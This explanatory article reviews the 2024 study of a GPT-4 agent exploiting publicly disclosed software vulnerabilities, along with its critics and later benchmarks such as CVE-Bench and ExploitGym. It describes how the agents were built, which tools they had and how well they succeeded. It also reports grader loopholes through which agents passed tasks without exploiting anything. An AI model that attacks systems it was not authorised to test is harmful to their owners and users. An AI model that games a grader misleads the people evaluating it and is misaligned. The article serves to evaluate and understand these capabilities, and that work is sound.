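# "LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities": the 2024 study by Fang, Bindu, Gupta and Kang

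## What the study tested: one-day vulnerabilities and a simple GPT-4 agent

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, reported that a program built around GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, exploited 13 of 15 publicly known security flaws when given a short public description of each. Without the descriptions, it exploited one. Nine other language models and two automated vulnerability scanners exploited none.

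The four authors worked at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, in a group led by Daniel Kang. Their paper uses some terms from computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its makers did not intend, such as reveal private data or run a stranger's commands. To exploit a vulnerability is to take advantage of it, and an exploit is the actions or code used to do so. People who find a vulnerability usually report it to the software's maker, who writes a fix, called a patch. Many vulnerabilities then get a numbered entry in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The short text in that entry is the CVE description.

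Such a description can be very brief. The one for CVE-2023-1119, a flaw in two add-ons for the website software WordPress, is a single sentence that names the add-ons, the affected versions, and the cause and type of the flaw. It doesn't explain how to exploit the flaw. Many disclosures lack step-by-step instructions, as Fang and colleagues point out, so an attacker has to work them out.

### Disclosed but not yet patched

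Fang and colleagues define a one-day vulnerability (some writers say n-day) as one that has been made public but not yet patched in the system under attack. In their timeline, someone discovers at *t* = 0 that a certain series of actions exploits the system, the vulnerability becomes public at *t* = 1, and the system is patched at some later time *t* = *n*.

At *t* = *n*, somebody installs the patch on a particular machine. The software's maker has typically released the patch before the CVE entry appears, so the dangerous gap exists largely because users have not yet installed it. Some IT teams take as long as a month to patch a critical flaw after learning of it, according to an Axios story quoted in *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites* (Adams, 2024), an account published by the university.

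A zero-day vulnerability, by contrast, is unknown to the people who run the software, so it falls before *t* = 1 on the timeline. The study simulated this situation by withholding the CVE description from the agent, although the flaws were already public.

Several accounts of the study confused one-day with zero-day vulnerabilities. *GPT-4 Demonstrated Capable of Autonomously Exploiting Real-World Security Vulnerabilities*, an entry in the public AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), includes an AI-generated note that refers to "zero-day vulnerabilities". The OECD warns that the monitor does not represent its official views. According to a summary on the same page, GPT-4 read public advisories, which could not exist for a zero-day. Maruccia made the same error in the headline of *GPT-4 can exploit zero-day security vulnerabilities all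 by itself* and added that no patches were available at the time; a reader corrected the term in the comments. The error exaggerates the result, because an agent that could reliably exploit undisclosed flaws would endanger even the most carefully maintained systems, whereas the agent in this study did well only against flaws that installing updates promptly would usually have fixed.

### From practice websites to real software

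Two months earlier, the group had published a first experiment, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024). They built 15 websites, each with a working database and a deliberate vulnerability, and ran them in a sandbox, an environment cut off from real systems. They rated four of the vulnerabilities easy, six medium and five hard. They set a goal for each site, such as stealing private user information, and gave the agent ten minutes to reach it. They did not tell the agent which vulnerability to look for.

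The agent had five tries at each site, and Fang and colleagues counted a site as hacked if any try succeeded. They chose this measure, called pass at 5, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. GPT-4 hacked 11 of the 15 sites (73.3%). GPT-3.5, its predecessor, hacked one (6.7%), and eight open models, whose trained weights anyone can download, hacked none. The agent could read six public documents about web hacking and had detailed instructions on how to do the work. When the researchers removed both, GPT-4's success rate fell to 13%.

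Practice targets like these are common in security training, where they are called "capture the flag". They tend to be cleaner than real systems, and their flaws take textbook forms. GPT-4 succeeded in every run on two of the easy sites, and the authors suspected this was because its training data contained many examples of those two attacks, which tutorials often use. They also tested the agent on about 50 older live websites, where it found one vulnerability. This is weak evidence about its skill, since nobody knew how many of the 50 had a vulnerability.

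By April the group was calling such targets toy problems and had moved to software that people use. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation with a programme on the risks of advanced AI, recommended $800,000 for a project led by Kang to build benchmarks of how well language-model agents hack. Good Ventures' *University of Illinois Foundation* dates the award to January 2024. The acknowledgements in both papers list Open Philanthropy as a funder of part of the research, but don't name a grant.

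### The fifteen vulnerabilities

Fang and colleagues took 14 of their 15 vulnerabilities from the CVE catalogue. Their main criterion was that they could reproduce the flaw themselves. That ruled out closed-source software, because a vendor has usually patched the product by the time the CVE entry appears and outsiders cannot rebuild the old version. It also ruled out many open-source flaws, because the entry was too vague, the software relied on unspecified components, or the packaged copy no longer ran.

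This selection method is reasonable for building a test, but the 15 vulnerabilities cannot be treated as representative of the whole catalogue. Fang and colleagues do not report how many entries they rejected. A flaw that four researchers could reproduce from public information is also likely to have a clearer description than most, and the agent worked from those descriptions.

The table groups them by type. The ratings are the severity scores that the authors list, on a scale that runs to 10.

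| Type of flaw | What it allows | Software and severity |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | Running a script in another visitor's browser | Two WordPress plugins (6.1, medium, each); Travel Journal (6.1, medium); Iris (4.6, medium); Gnuboard, where it leads to code execution (unrated) |
| Remote code execution | Running commands on someone else's machine | Hertzbeat (9.8, critical); Astropy (8.4, high); Peering Manager (8.1, high); Symfony 1 (5.0, medium) |
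| Cross-site request forgery | Making a logged-in user's browser send a request the user did not intend | A web application where it leads to code execution (8.8, high); LedgerSMB, where it gives administrator rights (7.5, high) |
| SQL injection | Slipping commands to the database behind a website | A WordPress plugin (9.8, critical) |
| Key leakage | Obtaining a secret key | alf.io, a ticket reservation system (8.8, high) |
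| Container escape | Getting out of an isolated compartment on a server | runc (8.6, high) |
| Concurrency attack | Making a database process simultaneous requests wrongly | WooCommerce (unrated) |

Eight of the 15 vulnerabilities are rated high or critical in severity. Most of the 15 are flaws in web applications. The clearest exceptions are those in Astropy, a Python package, and runc, software that manages containers.

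The two medium-rated WordPress plugin vulnerabilities have the same catalogue number. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-1119* (2023), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, traces both to a third-party library that both plugins use. Fang and colleagues count them separately, so their 14 catalogued vulnerabilities come from 13 entries. The agent still had to navigate two different plugins, but with only 15 vulnerabilities in the study, a near-duplicate has some effect on the overall results.

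The fifteenth vulnerability, ACIDRain, has no CVE entry. Warszawski and Bailis coined the name in *ACIDRain* (2017) for attacks that send a web application many requests at once, so that operations that should happen in sequence overlap. For example, two simultaneous withdrawals may each check the same balance, and both may go through. They examined 12 online-shop platforms and found 22 such vulnerabilities, in software used by about two million websites. Fang and colleagues included ACIDRain because it is complex and severe, and reproduced it on WooCommerce, one of those platforms. They had no CVE description to give the agent and appear to have given it the attack's name instead, since their system diagram shows a user asking for ACIDRain specifically.

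They also write that a form of ACIDRain was used to steal $50 million from a cryptocurrency exchange. This seems to combine two separate thefts, though the experiment doesn't depend on it. The exchange that Warszawski and Bailis describe is Flexcoin, which lost all its stored bitcoins in March 2014 and had to close. The $50 million was taken from the DAO, an experimental investment fund, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported, drawing on the New York Times.

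A model's training data may include a description of an old vulnerability, or even a working exploit for it. Researchers therefore check whether a vulnerability was published after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. Fang and colleagues give GPT-4's cutoff as 6 November 2023 and count 11 of the 15 vulnerabilities as published later.

The study's cutoff date for GPT-4's training data is probably wrong, and correcting it would strengthen the study's case. Crouse (2023), in *OpenAI DevDay*, records 6 November 2023 as the day OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI's announcement gave April 2023 as the model's knowledge cutoff and listed the same prices that the group reports paying. If the study used GPT-4 Turbo, the two plugins under CVE-2023-1119, published in July 2023, also postdate its training data, and the number of vulnerabilities past the cutoff rises from 11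 to 13.

### The agent

A language model on its own produces text. To do anything else it needs surrounding code that carries out what it writes. An LLM agent (LLM stands for large language model) is such a model run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, uses a tool, reads the result and chooses again. Fang and colleagues took their loop from Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, whose title is short for "reason and act". Applied to this task, it runs as follows:

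1. The model receives its context: the goal, the CVE description and a record of everything it has done so far.
2. It writes a "thought", a few words of reasoning about what the record shows and what to try next.
3. It names an action, meaning one of its tools and the input for that tool.
4. The surrounding code runs the tool and adds the output, called an observation, to the record.
5. The loop starts again with the longer record, until the model ends the attempt.

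ReAct differed from earlier designs in its use of thoughts. Yao and colleagues start with an ordinary agent, which picks from a set *A* of actions that affect its environment. They enlarge the set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. A thought is an action from *L*. It changes nothing outside the model and brings back no observation, but it is added to the context and so influences every later choice. On a text-based household game and a simulated shopping site, ReAct agents beat earlier, specially trained agents by 34 and 10 percentage points, respectively. Their characteristic failure was getting stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), a paper on language models for 3D printing, still presents the same cycle of thought, action and observation.

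Fang and colleagues gave the agent five kinds of tool:

- controls for a web browser
- a terminal, for typing commands to the computer
- web search results
- the ability to create and edit files
- a code interpreter

Web search, which was not among the tools the researchers had described in February, became a point of dispute because a search can find an exploit that somebody else has already published. Rohlf (2024) rejected the paper's conclusions in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, ten days after the paper's release.

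The prompt, the instructions given to the model at the start, was 1,056 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), or perhaps 800 words. It was detailed, and it encouraged the agent to be creative, keep going and try different approaches. The whole agent took 91 lines of code, including logging and debugging, but much of its functionality came from LangChain, a free library for building agents, and OpenAI's own service for running them. Both were available to any paying developer.

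Fang and colleagues left out two features that other agent builders were already using: a separate planner, which would draw up a strategy before the agent acts, and subagents, which are further copies of the model that each take on part of the job. A single model with one growing record did all the work. Its runs averaged between 11 and 49 actions, depending on the vulnerability. One successful attack took 100 actions, 70 of them spent navigating a WordPress site. Without a CVE description, the agent typically chose one type of attack and did not go back to try another. The researchers expected planning and subagents to improve the results, so they did not consider this the best agent that could be built with GPT-4.

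### How the authors judged success, and what they withheld

The authors ran all the attacks in a sandbox, against copies of the vulnerable software that they had set up themselves, and judged manually whether each run had exploited the vulnerability. They don't describe a list of goals set in advance, like the one they had for every website in their February study. Success against a cross-site scripting flaw looks quite different from success against a container, and readers have to trust the authors' judgement of each.

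Outsiders cannot easily rerun the experiment because the prompt was not released publicly. Fang and colleagues showed their findings to OpenAI before publication, and OpenAI asked them to withhold it. They agreed, but offered the prompt to others on request, as they had done in February. An OpenAI spokesperson later thanked them for sharing their work, in a statement to The Register that Adams reproduces. Withholding attack instructions is normal practice in security research, but it matters more than usual here because the researchers suspected that the prompt explained most of the difference between their agent and a weaker one that Mary Phuong and colleagues had tested at about the same time.

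## What the 87% and 7% success rates measure

GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 vulnerabilities in at least one of five runs. This pass at 5 rate is the 87% in the study's abstract. The overall success rate, the share of all individual runs that succeeded, was 40%.

| System | Pass at 5 | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with CVE descriptions | 86.7% (13 of 15) | 40% |
| GPT-4 without CVE descriptions | 7% (1 of 15) | not reported |
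| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Eight open models | 0% | 0% |
| ZAP and Metasploit (scanners) | 0% | not applicable |

The zero for the scanners means less than the zeros for the models. ZAP and Metasploit are free tools popular with penetration testers, whom organisations pay to attack their own systems. Fang and colleagues could not run them on several of the vulnerabilities, such as those in Python packages, and don't say how many. They also point out that neither tool can exploit a vulnerability autonomously. The result suggests that standard tools would have missed these flaws, but it doesn't show how GPT-4 compares with a tool built for the same job.

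### Five tries at each vulnerability

The agent made five runs on each of 15 vulnerabilities, and 40% of those 75 runs, or 30, succeeded. If every run had the same 40% chance of success, whatever the vulnerability, the chance of at least one success in five runs would be 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. At that rate, the agent would exploit about 14 of the 15 vulnerabilities. It exploited 13, so repetition alone can account for the gap between 40% and 87%.

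Pass at 5 is a suitable measure for an attacker who can retry without risk. Nobody was monitoring the sandbox, and a failed run cost only a little money. On a live system, a failed attempt may alert the defenders or break something. The attacker also has to recognise which attempt worked, which the researchers did by hand. For a single attempt on a guarded system, the 40% success rate is more relevant, although it was also measured on an undefended target.

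The agent never exploited the vulnerabilities in Iris, a platform on which security teams share notes about incidents, and Hertzbeat, a monitoring tool. Fang and colleagues offer a reason for each failure. Iris relies on JavaScript for navigation, and the agent kept trying to use forms and buttons before taking the steps that make them available. The detailed description of the Hertzbeat flaw is in Chinese, which may have confused an agent prompted in English. Both explanations are plausible, but the failures could also be due to chance. If every run had a 40% chance of success, the agent would fail all five runs on two or more of the 15 vulnerabilities about a third of the time. Fang and colleagues don't report how many runs succeeded for each vulnerability, so readers cannot tell whether these two were harder to exploit or the agent was unlucky.

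Both failures involved vulnerabilities from February 2024, after GPT-4's knowledge cutoff. By the authors' count, the agent exploited 9 of the 11 vulnerabilities that postdate the cutoff (82%) and all four of the older ones. With the earlier cutoff that OpenAI announced for GPT-4 Turbo, it would have exploited 11 of the 13 later vulnerabilities (85%). These differences are too small to be evidence that the older vulnerabilities were easier to exploit.

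With only 15 vulnerabilities tested, the margins of error are wide. The exact 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates compatible with the result, is 60% to 98% for the 13 of 15 exploited with descriptions and near 0% to 32% for the 1 of 15 exploited without them. These two intervals do not overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap between the rates. Every other model scored 0 of 15, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 22%. All these calculations assume a random sample, which the 15 vulnerabilities were not, so the uncertainty about other vulnerabilities is greater than the intervals indicate.

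### What the agent did without the descriptions

Fang and colleagues retested only GPT-4 without the descriptions, because the other models had failed even with them. The agent now had to find each vulnerability before it could exploit it.

They also checked how often the agent identified the correct vulnerability in at least one of its five runs. It did so for five of the 15 vulnerabilities (33.3%) and exploited one of those five. They conclude that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it. The drop in success from 87% to 7% supports this conclusion better than these counts do. If identification had been the only obstacle, an agent that exploits 87% of the vulnerabilities described to it should have exploited about four of the five it identified. The CVE descriptions evidently gave the agent information it did not find on its own, perhaps the exact component at fault and the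 cause.

The agent also rarely switched to a second type of attack, even when it had listed several at the start. The task was longer without the description, yet the agent took fewer actions per run, an average of 21.3 compared with 24.3. Fang and colleagues suspect that the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, was part of the reason.

They write that the agent identified 55.6% of the 11 vulnerabilities published after the cutoff in this test, which is probably a mistake. No whole number out of 11 gives 55.6% (six would be 54.5%), but five out of nine does. The agent had exploited nine of the post-cutoff vulnerabilities when given descriptions, so they may have divided by nine instead of 11. In that case the correct rate is 45%, and all five vulnerabilities that the agent identified postdate the cutoff.

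### The same agent on 14 web vulnerabilities

Kang's group reran the agent in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2026), using 14 web application flaws published after the knowledge cutoff of their GPT-4 version. Four of these were also among the original 15: the flaws in Travel Journal, LedgerSMB and alf.io, and a cross-site request forgery flaw in flusity-CMS, a program for managing websites.

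Zhu and colleagues' paper is mainly about a new multi-agent system, which exploited six of the 14 vulnerabilities (42%). Its success rate was within a factor of 1.8 of the old agent's when the old agent had descriptions, and 2.0 times the old agent's when the old agent had none. These ratios imply that the old agent exploited about 11 of the 14 (79%) with descriptions and about three (21%) without, though neither count is a published figure.

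On that reading, the 87% was not a fluke of the original 15 vulnerabilities. In the 2024 study, the agent had already exploited all four of the shared vulnerabilities, so it must have exploited at least seven of the ten new ones. This time, however, Zhu and colleagues gave it the vulnerable endpoints (the addresses within the application where the flaws lie) as well as the description. They also chose the vulnerabilities by criteria similar to those of the 2024 study, and they acknowledge that restricting the set to open-source web software may have biased it.

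The new system was an answer to the old agent's poor exploration. Zhu and colleagues call it HPTSA, for hierarchical planning and task-specific agents, and it has three layers:

1. A planner explores the website and decides which kinds of attack to try on which pages.
2. A manager chooses the specialist agents for each job, reads what they found, and can send them back with more detailed instructions.
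3. Six specialists carry out the attacks. Four concentrate on one type of flaw each, one operates the ZAP scanner, and one is a generalist. Zhu and colleagues gave each specialist its own prompt and tools, and supplied background documents.

With the work divided this way, the supervising agents handle backtracking instead of the attacking agent. In one successful run on flusity-CMS, the cross-site scripting specialist made three attempts. The first ended with a list of ideas, the second exploited a different flaw from the one in the CVE entry, and the third exploited the right one. The SQL injection specialist then failed three times, but the manager used what it had found to direct the next specialist, which exploited the request forgery flaw on its first attempt.

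HPTSA's overall success rate was 18%, and the published ratio of 4.3 implies a rate of about 4% for the old agent without descriptions. Coordination contributed most to HPTSA's performance, since pass at 5 fell to a sixth of its original level when Zhu and colleagues removed the hierarchy and called the specialists at random. It fell to half when they replaced the specialists with a single general hacking agent, and to four fifths when they removed the documents. The comparison with the old agent somewhat favors HPTSA, because each HPTSA run includes many attempts by its specialists, so five runs amount to far more than five tries.

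The team of agents also failed on a flaw that the simpler agent had exploited from a description. The vulnerability, in the ticket reservation system alf.io, depends on an endpoint that neither the website nor the public documentation mentions. The team never found the endpoint, so it could not locate the flaw, and more planning could not make up for the missing information.

### CVE-Bench: vulnerabilities from a fixed period

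In the 2025 conference talk *CVE-Bench*, Kang asked whether AI could exploit as many vulnerabilities in the wild as the group's tests suggested. Kang quoted a success rate of up to 60% for HPTSA on 15 vulnerabilities, higher than the 42% on 14 in the published paper, and doubted that such a set was representative. To address this, the group built a larger benchmark that left less room to choose which vulnerabilities to include.

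*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) drew its sample from every CVE entry published between 1 May and 14 June 2024. It kept the 40 that were critical (a severity of at least 9.0), affected free, open-source web applications, did not depend on a particular platform, and could be reproduced. The fixed dates stopped the researchers from choosing flaws that suited their agents, but the need to reproduce each flaw still filtered the sample. Kang said about half of the candidates dropped out at that stage because they needed resources that the public could not get or because the vulnerable version was no longer available.

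Agents attempt each task with the CVE description (the one-day setting) or without it (the zero-day setting). In both settings they must achieve one of eight goals, such as reading a protected database table, logging in as the administrator or taking the site down, and a program checks whether they succeeded. The researchers confirmed that every task was possible by exploiting each vulnerability themselves, which typically took 5 to 24 hours, including the set-up.

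The benchmark's launch scores were far below 87%. Zhu and colleagues tested three agents built on GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4. In the zero-day setting, the best agent exploited about 10% of the vulnerabilities in five attempts. For the one-day setting, they give two figures, 13% in the introduction and 25% in the results. In *CyberEvolver* (2026), Fan, Li and colleagues collected published scores on the benchmark and list 12.5%, or five of 40, which agrees with the lower figure.

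Kang took the drop as a sign of how much the choice of vulnerabilities matters. That is probably partly right, but other things had changed too. The GPT-4 agent from the 2024 study was not among the three tested. The one most similar in design, a simple loop called Cy-Agent, had a success rate of 2.5%. All three had to stop after 30 steps. In the 2024 study, five of the 15 vulnerabilities had taken more than 30 actions on average, and the GPT-4 agent had exploited three of those five. Every target in CVE-Bench was critical, and a program, rather than the researchers, judged whether each attack had succeeded.

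The descriptions also made much less difference on CVE-Bench. Using the lower one-day figure, the best agents exploited five of 40 vulnerabilities with a description and four without. This is partly because any successful attack counted in the zero-day setting, and agents sometimes found an easier flaw than the one in the CVE entry. The large gap between 87% and 7% therefore measures how much descriptions helped a particular agent on a particular set of targets.

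Automatic judging also had faults. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang reported in *CVE-Bench v2.0* that agents had passed some tasks without exploiting anything. In three tasks, the agent was supposed to make the web application contact a forbidden server, but could pass by contacting the server itself. In nine others, the grader checked the database's log for a certain command, which could appear there without having run. Fixing these faults lowered success rates by up to 10% and 32.5%, respectively. These falls cannot be percentage points of the whole benchmark, since the three tasks make up only 7.5% of it and the nine make up 22.5%. Fan and colleagues later found that in the WordPress tasks, the grader could count the software's own start-up changes as a successful attack.

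Fan and colleagues used version 2.1 of the benchmark to test open models in 2026. Their system, CyberEvolver, rewrites an agent's instructions and reference notes after each failed attempt and allows up to 16 attempts per target. The table shows their results for Kimi-K2.5, the strongest of the four models they tested, beside other scores from their survey.

| Date | System | Version | Without description | With description |
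|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Best GPT-4o agents | original | 8% in one run, 10% in five | 7% in one run, 12.5% in five |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 1.0, 34 of 40 tasks | 90% in one run | not reported |
| May 2026 | Kimi-K2.5, simple agent | 2.1 | 18.3% in one run, 20% in 16 | 26.1% in one run, 37.5% in 16 |
| May 2026 | Kimi-K2.5 with CyberEvolver | 2.1 | 37.5% within 16 | 45% within 16 |

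The score for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's programming model, comes from its system card, the document OpenAI published with it on its capabilities and risks. The model had neither the vulnerability descriptions nor the applications' source code. Because OpenAI used version 1.0, the loopholes may have raised the score, but the two main ones cannot explain most of it. Even if all 12 tasks they affected were among the 34 and every success on them was false, the model would have succeeded in about 85% of its runs on the other 22. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited most of a harder set of vulnerabilities on the first try, less than two years after GPT-4, also without descriptions, had exploited one of 15 with five tries at each.

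## Whether the agent worked out the exploits itself, and whether the ability was emergent

A success rate counts working exploits, wherever they came from. "Autonomously exploit", the phrase in the study's title, can describe three different achievements:

- carrying out an exploit that somebody else has published, with no human guiding the steps
- building an exploit from a description of the vulnerability
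- finding the vulnerability as well as exploiting it

Fang and colleagues present the agent as having built the exploits itself. They stress that GPT-4 wrote working code to exploit the Astropy flaw, which became public after the model's knowledge cutoff. GPT-4 is therefore unlikely to have learned an exploit for it in training, but the agent could still have found one with its web search tool.

### Rohlf's objection

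Chris Rohlf had already criticised the group's experiment with practice websites, in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (Rohlf, 2024). Rohlf's objection to the April study rests on four premises:

1. The agent could search the web.
2. Public exploits existed for 11 of the vulnerabilities. The National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue built on the CVE entries, linked to every one of them, and most were only a few lines long.
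3. GPT-4 failed when Rohlf gave it a single CVE description and nothing else. The description lacked a technical detail that the public exploits contain.
4. Fang and colleagues released no prompts, code or model outputs, so outsiders cannot check what the agent read.

Rohlf concluded that GPT-4 worked as an "intelligent scanner and crawler" that joins existing pieces of code. On this view, the study demonstrated useful automation, but did not show that GPT-4 could build exploits or had an emergent capability.

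The first two premises show only that the agent could have copied most of its exploits. Two details in the paper make it more plausible that it did. First, the Chinese text that may have confused the agent on Hertzbeat was, as Rohlf points out, the security advisory, which includes an exploit. This explanation of the failure makes most sense if the agent was reading pages beyond the short CVE text. Second, GPT-4 wrote only about 1,700 tokens per run, or 70 per action, for its thoughts, commands and code together. That is enough for an exploit of a few lines but leaves little room for working out a complicated one.

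The Hertzbeat result also counts against Rohlf's argument, since the advisory contained an exploit and the agent still failed five times. And copying cannot explain every success. Rohlf found no public exploit for four of the 15 vulnerabilities, and the agent failed on only two of the 15, so it must have exploited at least two of those four. One was almost certainly ACIDRain, which has no catalogue entry and so no links to exploits. To exploit it, the agent had to learn how an online shop's checkout worked, then write and run a program suited to that checkout. The general attack was published in 2017, however, and may well have been in GPT-4's training data.

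Rohlf's own trial is weak evidence. It covered one vulnerability, apparently the container flaw in runc, and Rohlf doesn't mention an agent loop or a copy of the software to experiment on. An agent with a terminal can try something, read the error message and adjust.

The missing transcripts are a more serious problem. The agent's record listed every tool it used and every input it gave, so the researchers could have counted the runs in which it opened a page containing an exploit. Publishing that count would have answered much of the objection without revealing the prompt. Full transcripts would contain working attacks, which is a reason to be careful about releasing them, but by Rohlf's count most of those attacks were already public.

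Even if the agent copied every exploit it could find, it still had to use them on real software with menus, forms and error messages. It took an average of 24 actions per run. Some pages exceeded the 512 kB limit on what a tool could return, so the agent had to pick out buttons and forms without seeing the whole page. Rohlf accepts that this kind of automation is valuable.

The origin of an exploit may not matter much to someone running an unpatched server. Koshy (2024), in *Excellent piece by Chris Rohlf*, recommended Rohlf's critique to Dailydave, a security mailing list. In a follow-up message, Koshy argued that what matters is how quickly attackers exploit flaws and how quickly people patch them, but allowed that this was probably a separate issue. The origin matters most just after a disclosure, before anyone has published an exploit, because an agent that can only copy exploits can't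 help an attacker then.

### The missing experiment

To tell whether the agent built the exploits itself or copied them, a study would have to vary independently whether the agent has the vulnerability description and whether it can search the web. Fang and colleagues varied only the description.

| | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| With CVE description | 87% | not tested |
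| Without CVE description | 7% | not tested |

The 7% is in the left-hand column on the assumption that search stayed on, since the paper mentions no change except removing the description. Removing it took away both an account of the flaw and the details an attacker would type into a search engine. The fall from 87% to 7% therefore cannot show whether the agent used the description to understand the flaw or to search for an exploit.

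The result missing from the top right-hand cell would have settled most of the dispute. A success rate near 87% would have meant the agent built its exploits from the descriptions, while a steep fall, especially on the 11 vulnerabilities with public exploits, would have supported Rohlf. Filling the cell required 75 more runs of an existing agent with one tool switched off.

The group's later paper on teams of agents partly addresses the problem. Zhu and colleagues write that they manually ensured their own agents did not search for the vulnerabilities, "via search engines or otherwise". They don't say this about the original agent, so its high success rate in their rerun doesn't show whether it could work out the exploits without searching.

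The team's own six successes are more informative, because its GPT-4 agents had no descriptions of the flaws and did not look them up. These successes are the best available evidence that GPT-4 could do more than copy, at least when several agents divided the work. Outsiders still have to trust the team's check that the agents did not look the flaws up, because the team again withheld its code and prompts.

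### Later tests without web search

Anthropic ran something close to the missing experiment on much newer models. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the company's models could turn security patches into exploits without internet access.

The first half of the study used 18 patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. The model received the changed lines of code, the name of the component, a severity rating, and copies of the program from before and after the fix, but not the advisory text or the original reporter's example. It first had to write an input that crashed only the unpatched version. It then tried to turn the crash into an exploit that read a secret file, again only on the unpatched version. It had three attempts per vulnerability at each stage.

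The second half covered 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. All dated from January and February 2026, after the knowledge cutoff of every model tested. The models had the compiled programs and an approximate reconstruction of the source code, but not the source code itself. This time they also received Microsoft's short public advisories. A full exploit had to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

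| Model | Firefox: crash | Firefox: exploit | Windows: crash | Windows: full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 of 18 | 8 of 18 | 18 of 21 | 8 of 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 of 18 | 2 of 18 | 15 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. It could not have looked up the exploits during the test. However, a patch reveals more than a typical CVE description about where the faulty code is. The Firefox tests also ran on a stand-alone version of the JavaScript engine, so the exploits alone would not have taken over a user's browser.

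A larger test with models from several companies had a similar result. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in Chrome's JavaScript engine and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it. It had to extend that input into an exploit that ran code without permission and retrieved a secret value. The researchers blocked almost all internet access, and a second AI agent reviewed each success to reject any that reproduced a known public exploit or used a different flaw.

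With standard defences switched off, one attempt per task and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (17%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%). When Wang and colleagues reran those successes with the defences on, 45 of Mythos Preview's and 21 of GPT-5.5's still worked. These rates are far below 87%, but the targets are far harder than the web applications that made up most of the 2024 set. Many require an attacker to work out how a program arranges its memory while it runs.

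Mythos Preview also retrieved the secret in another 69 tasks, and GPT-5.5 in another 90, by exploiting a flaw other than the assigned one. Often the agents had found a more useful flaw nearby. Less often, they concluded that the assigned flaw was unusable and looked for another. Wang and colleagues did not count these as successes, partly because an agent may already have information about flaws in old software.

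By the end of 2026, models could also find their own route into a defended network. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, built a simulated network without planting a route for an attacker. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run.

Rohlf's title says that LLM agents cannot autonomously exploit one-day vulnerabilities. That is now false as a general statement. But the later tests used models two years newer, so they don't resolve the doubt about whether the 2024 agent worked out the exploits itself.

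### Was the ability emergent?

Fang and colleagues wrote that their results "suggest an 'emergent capability' in GPT-4", and added that the question needed more investigation. They cited two papers that disagree about emergence. Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that nobody could have predicted it from the smaller models' results. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the choice of measure can make an ability appear to emerge suddenly. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, steady improvement can look like no progress followed by sudden success.

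Exploitation is especially prone to this effect because it takes many steps. Suppose an attack needs 24 actions, roughly the average in the study. If each action works independently with probability *p*, and a single failure ruins the run, the chance of success is *p*²⁴.

| Reliability per action | Success in one run | At least one success in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 90% | 8% | 34% |
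| 96.25% | 40% | 92% |

The bottom row matches GPT-4's overall success rate. A model that got 80% of its actions right would have had about a 70% chance of failing all 75 runs and so scoring zero. On the same assumptions, a model that got 90% right would almost certainly have succeeded at least once, so the other nine models were probably less reliable than that. Real agents can recover from mistakes, so the calculation underestimates their success rates, but it shows how a moderate difference in reliability can lead to one model succeeding 40% of the time and another never succeeding.

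Later studies have measured some of the progress that an all-or-nothing score misses. In the Windows half of Anthropic's study, Opus 4.8 scored zero on full control, but in several attempts it built important parts of an exploit and failed only to join them together. A benchmark called ExploitBench gives credit for such parts. Its scale, as described by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs from reaching the vulnerable code, through crashing the program, to running any code the attacker likes. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and its American counterpart, applied this test to Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Kimi K3 scored 32% on the graded scale, and GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese model, scored 24%. On the final step, Kimi K3 had 0 successes out of 41, against an average of 20 for the strongest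 models.

Some jumps in ability remain even with graded scoring. In the Firefox tests, Mythos Preview was only slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 at producing crashes, 14 to 11, but it turned more than half of its crashes into exploits, while Opus 4.8 did so with fewer than a fifth. The argument about measurement is also more about predictability than danger. An attacker needs the whole exploit, so a model that has just become able to complete the last step is a new threat even if its skills grew gradually.

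The choice of models also weakens the claim of emergence. Showing that an ability appears with size requires a series of similar models that differ mainly in size. The ten models in the study came from several developers. The clearest such series was the three versions of Llama 2, Meta's open model, and all three scored zero. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were successive products, and the study tested no model between them, which left only two data points for a trend. GPT-3.5 had also hacked one practice website in February, which suggests some ability below GPT-4's level.

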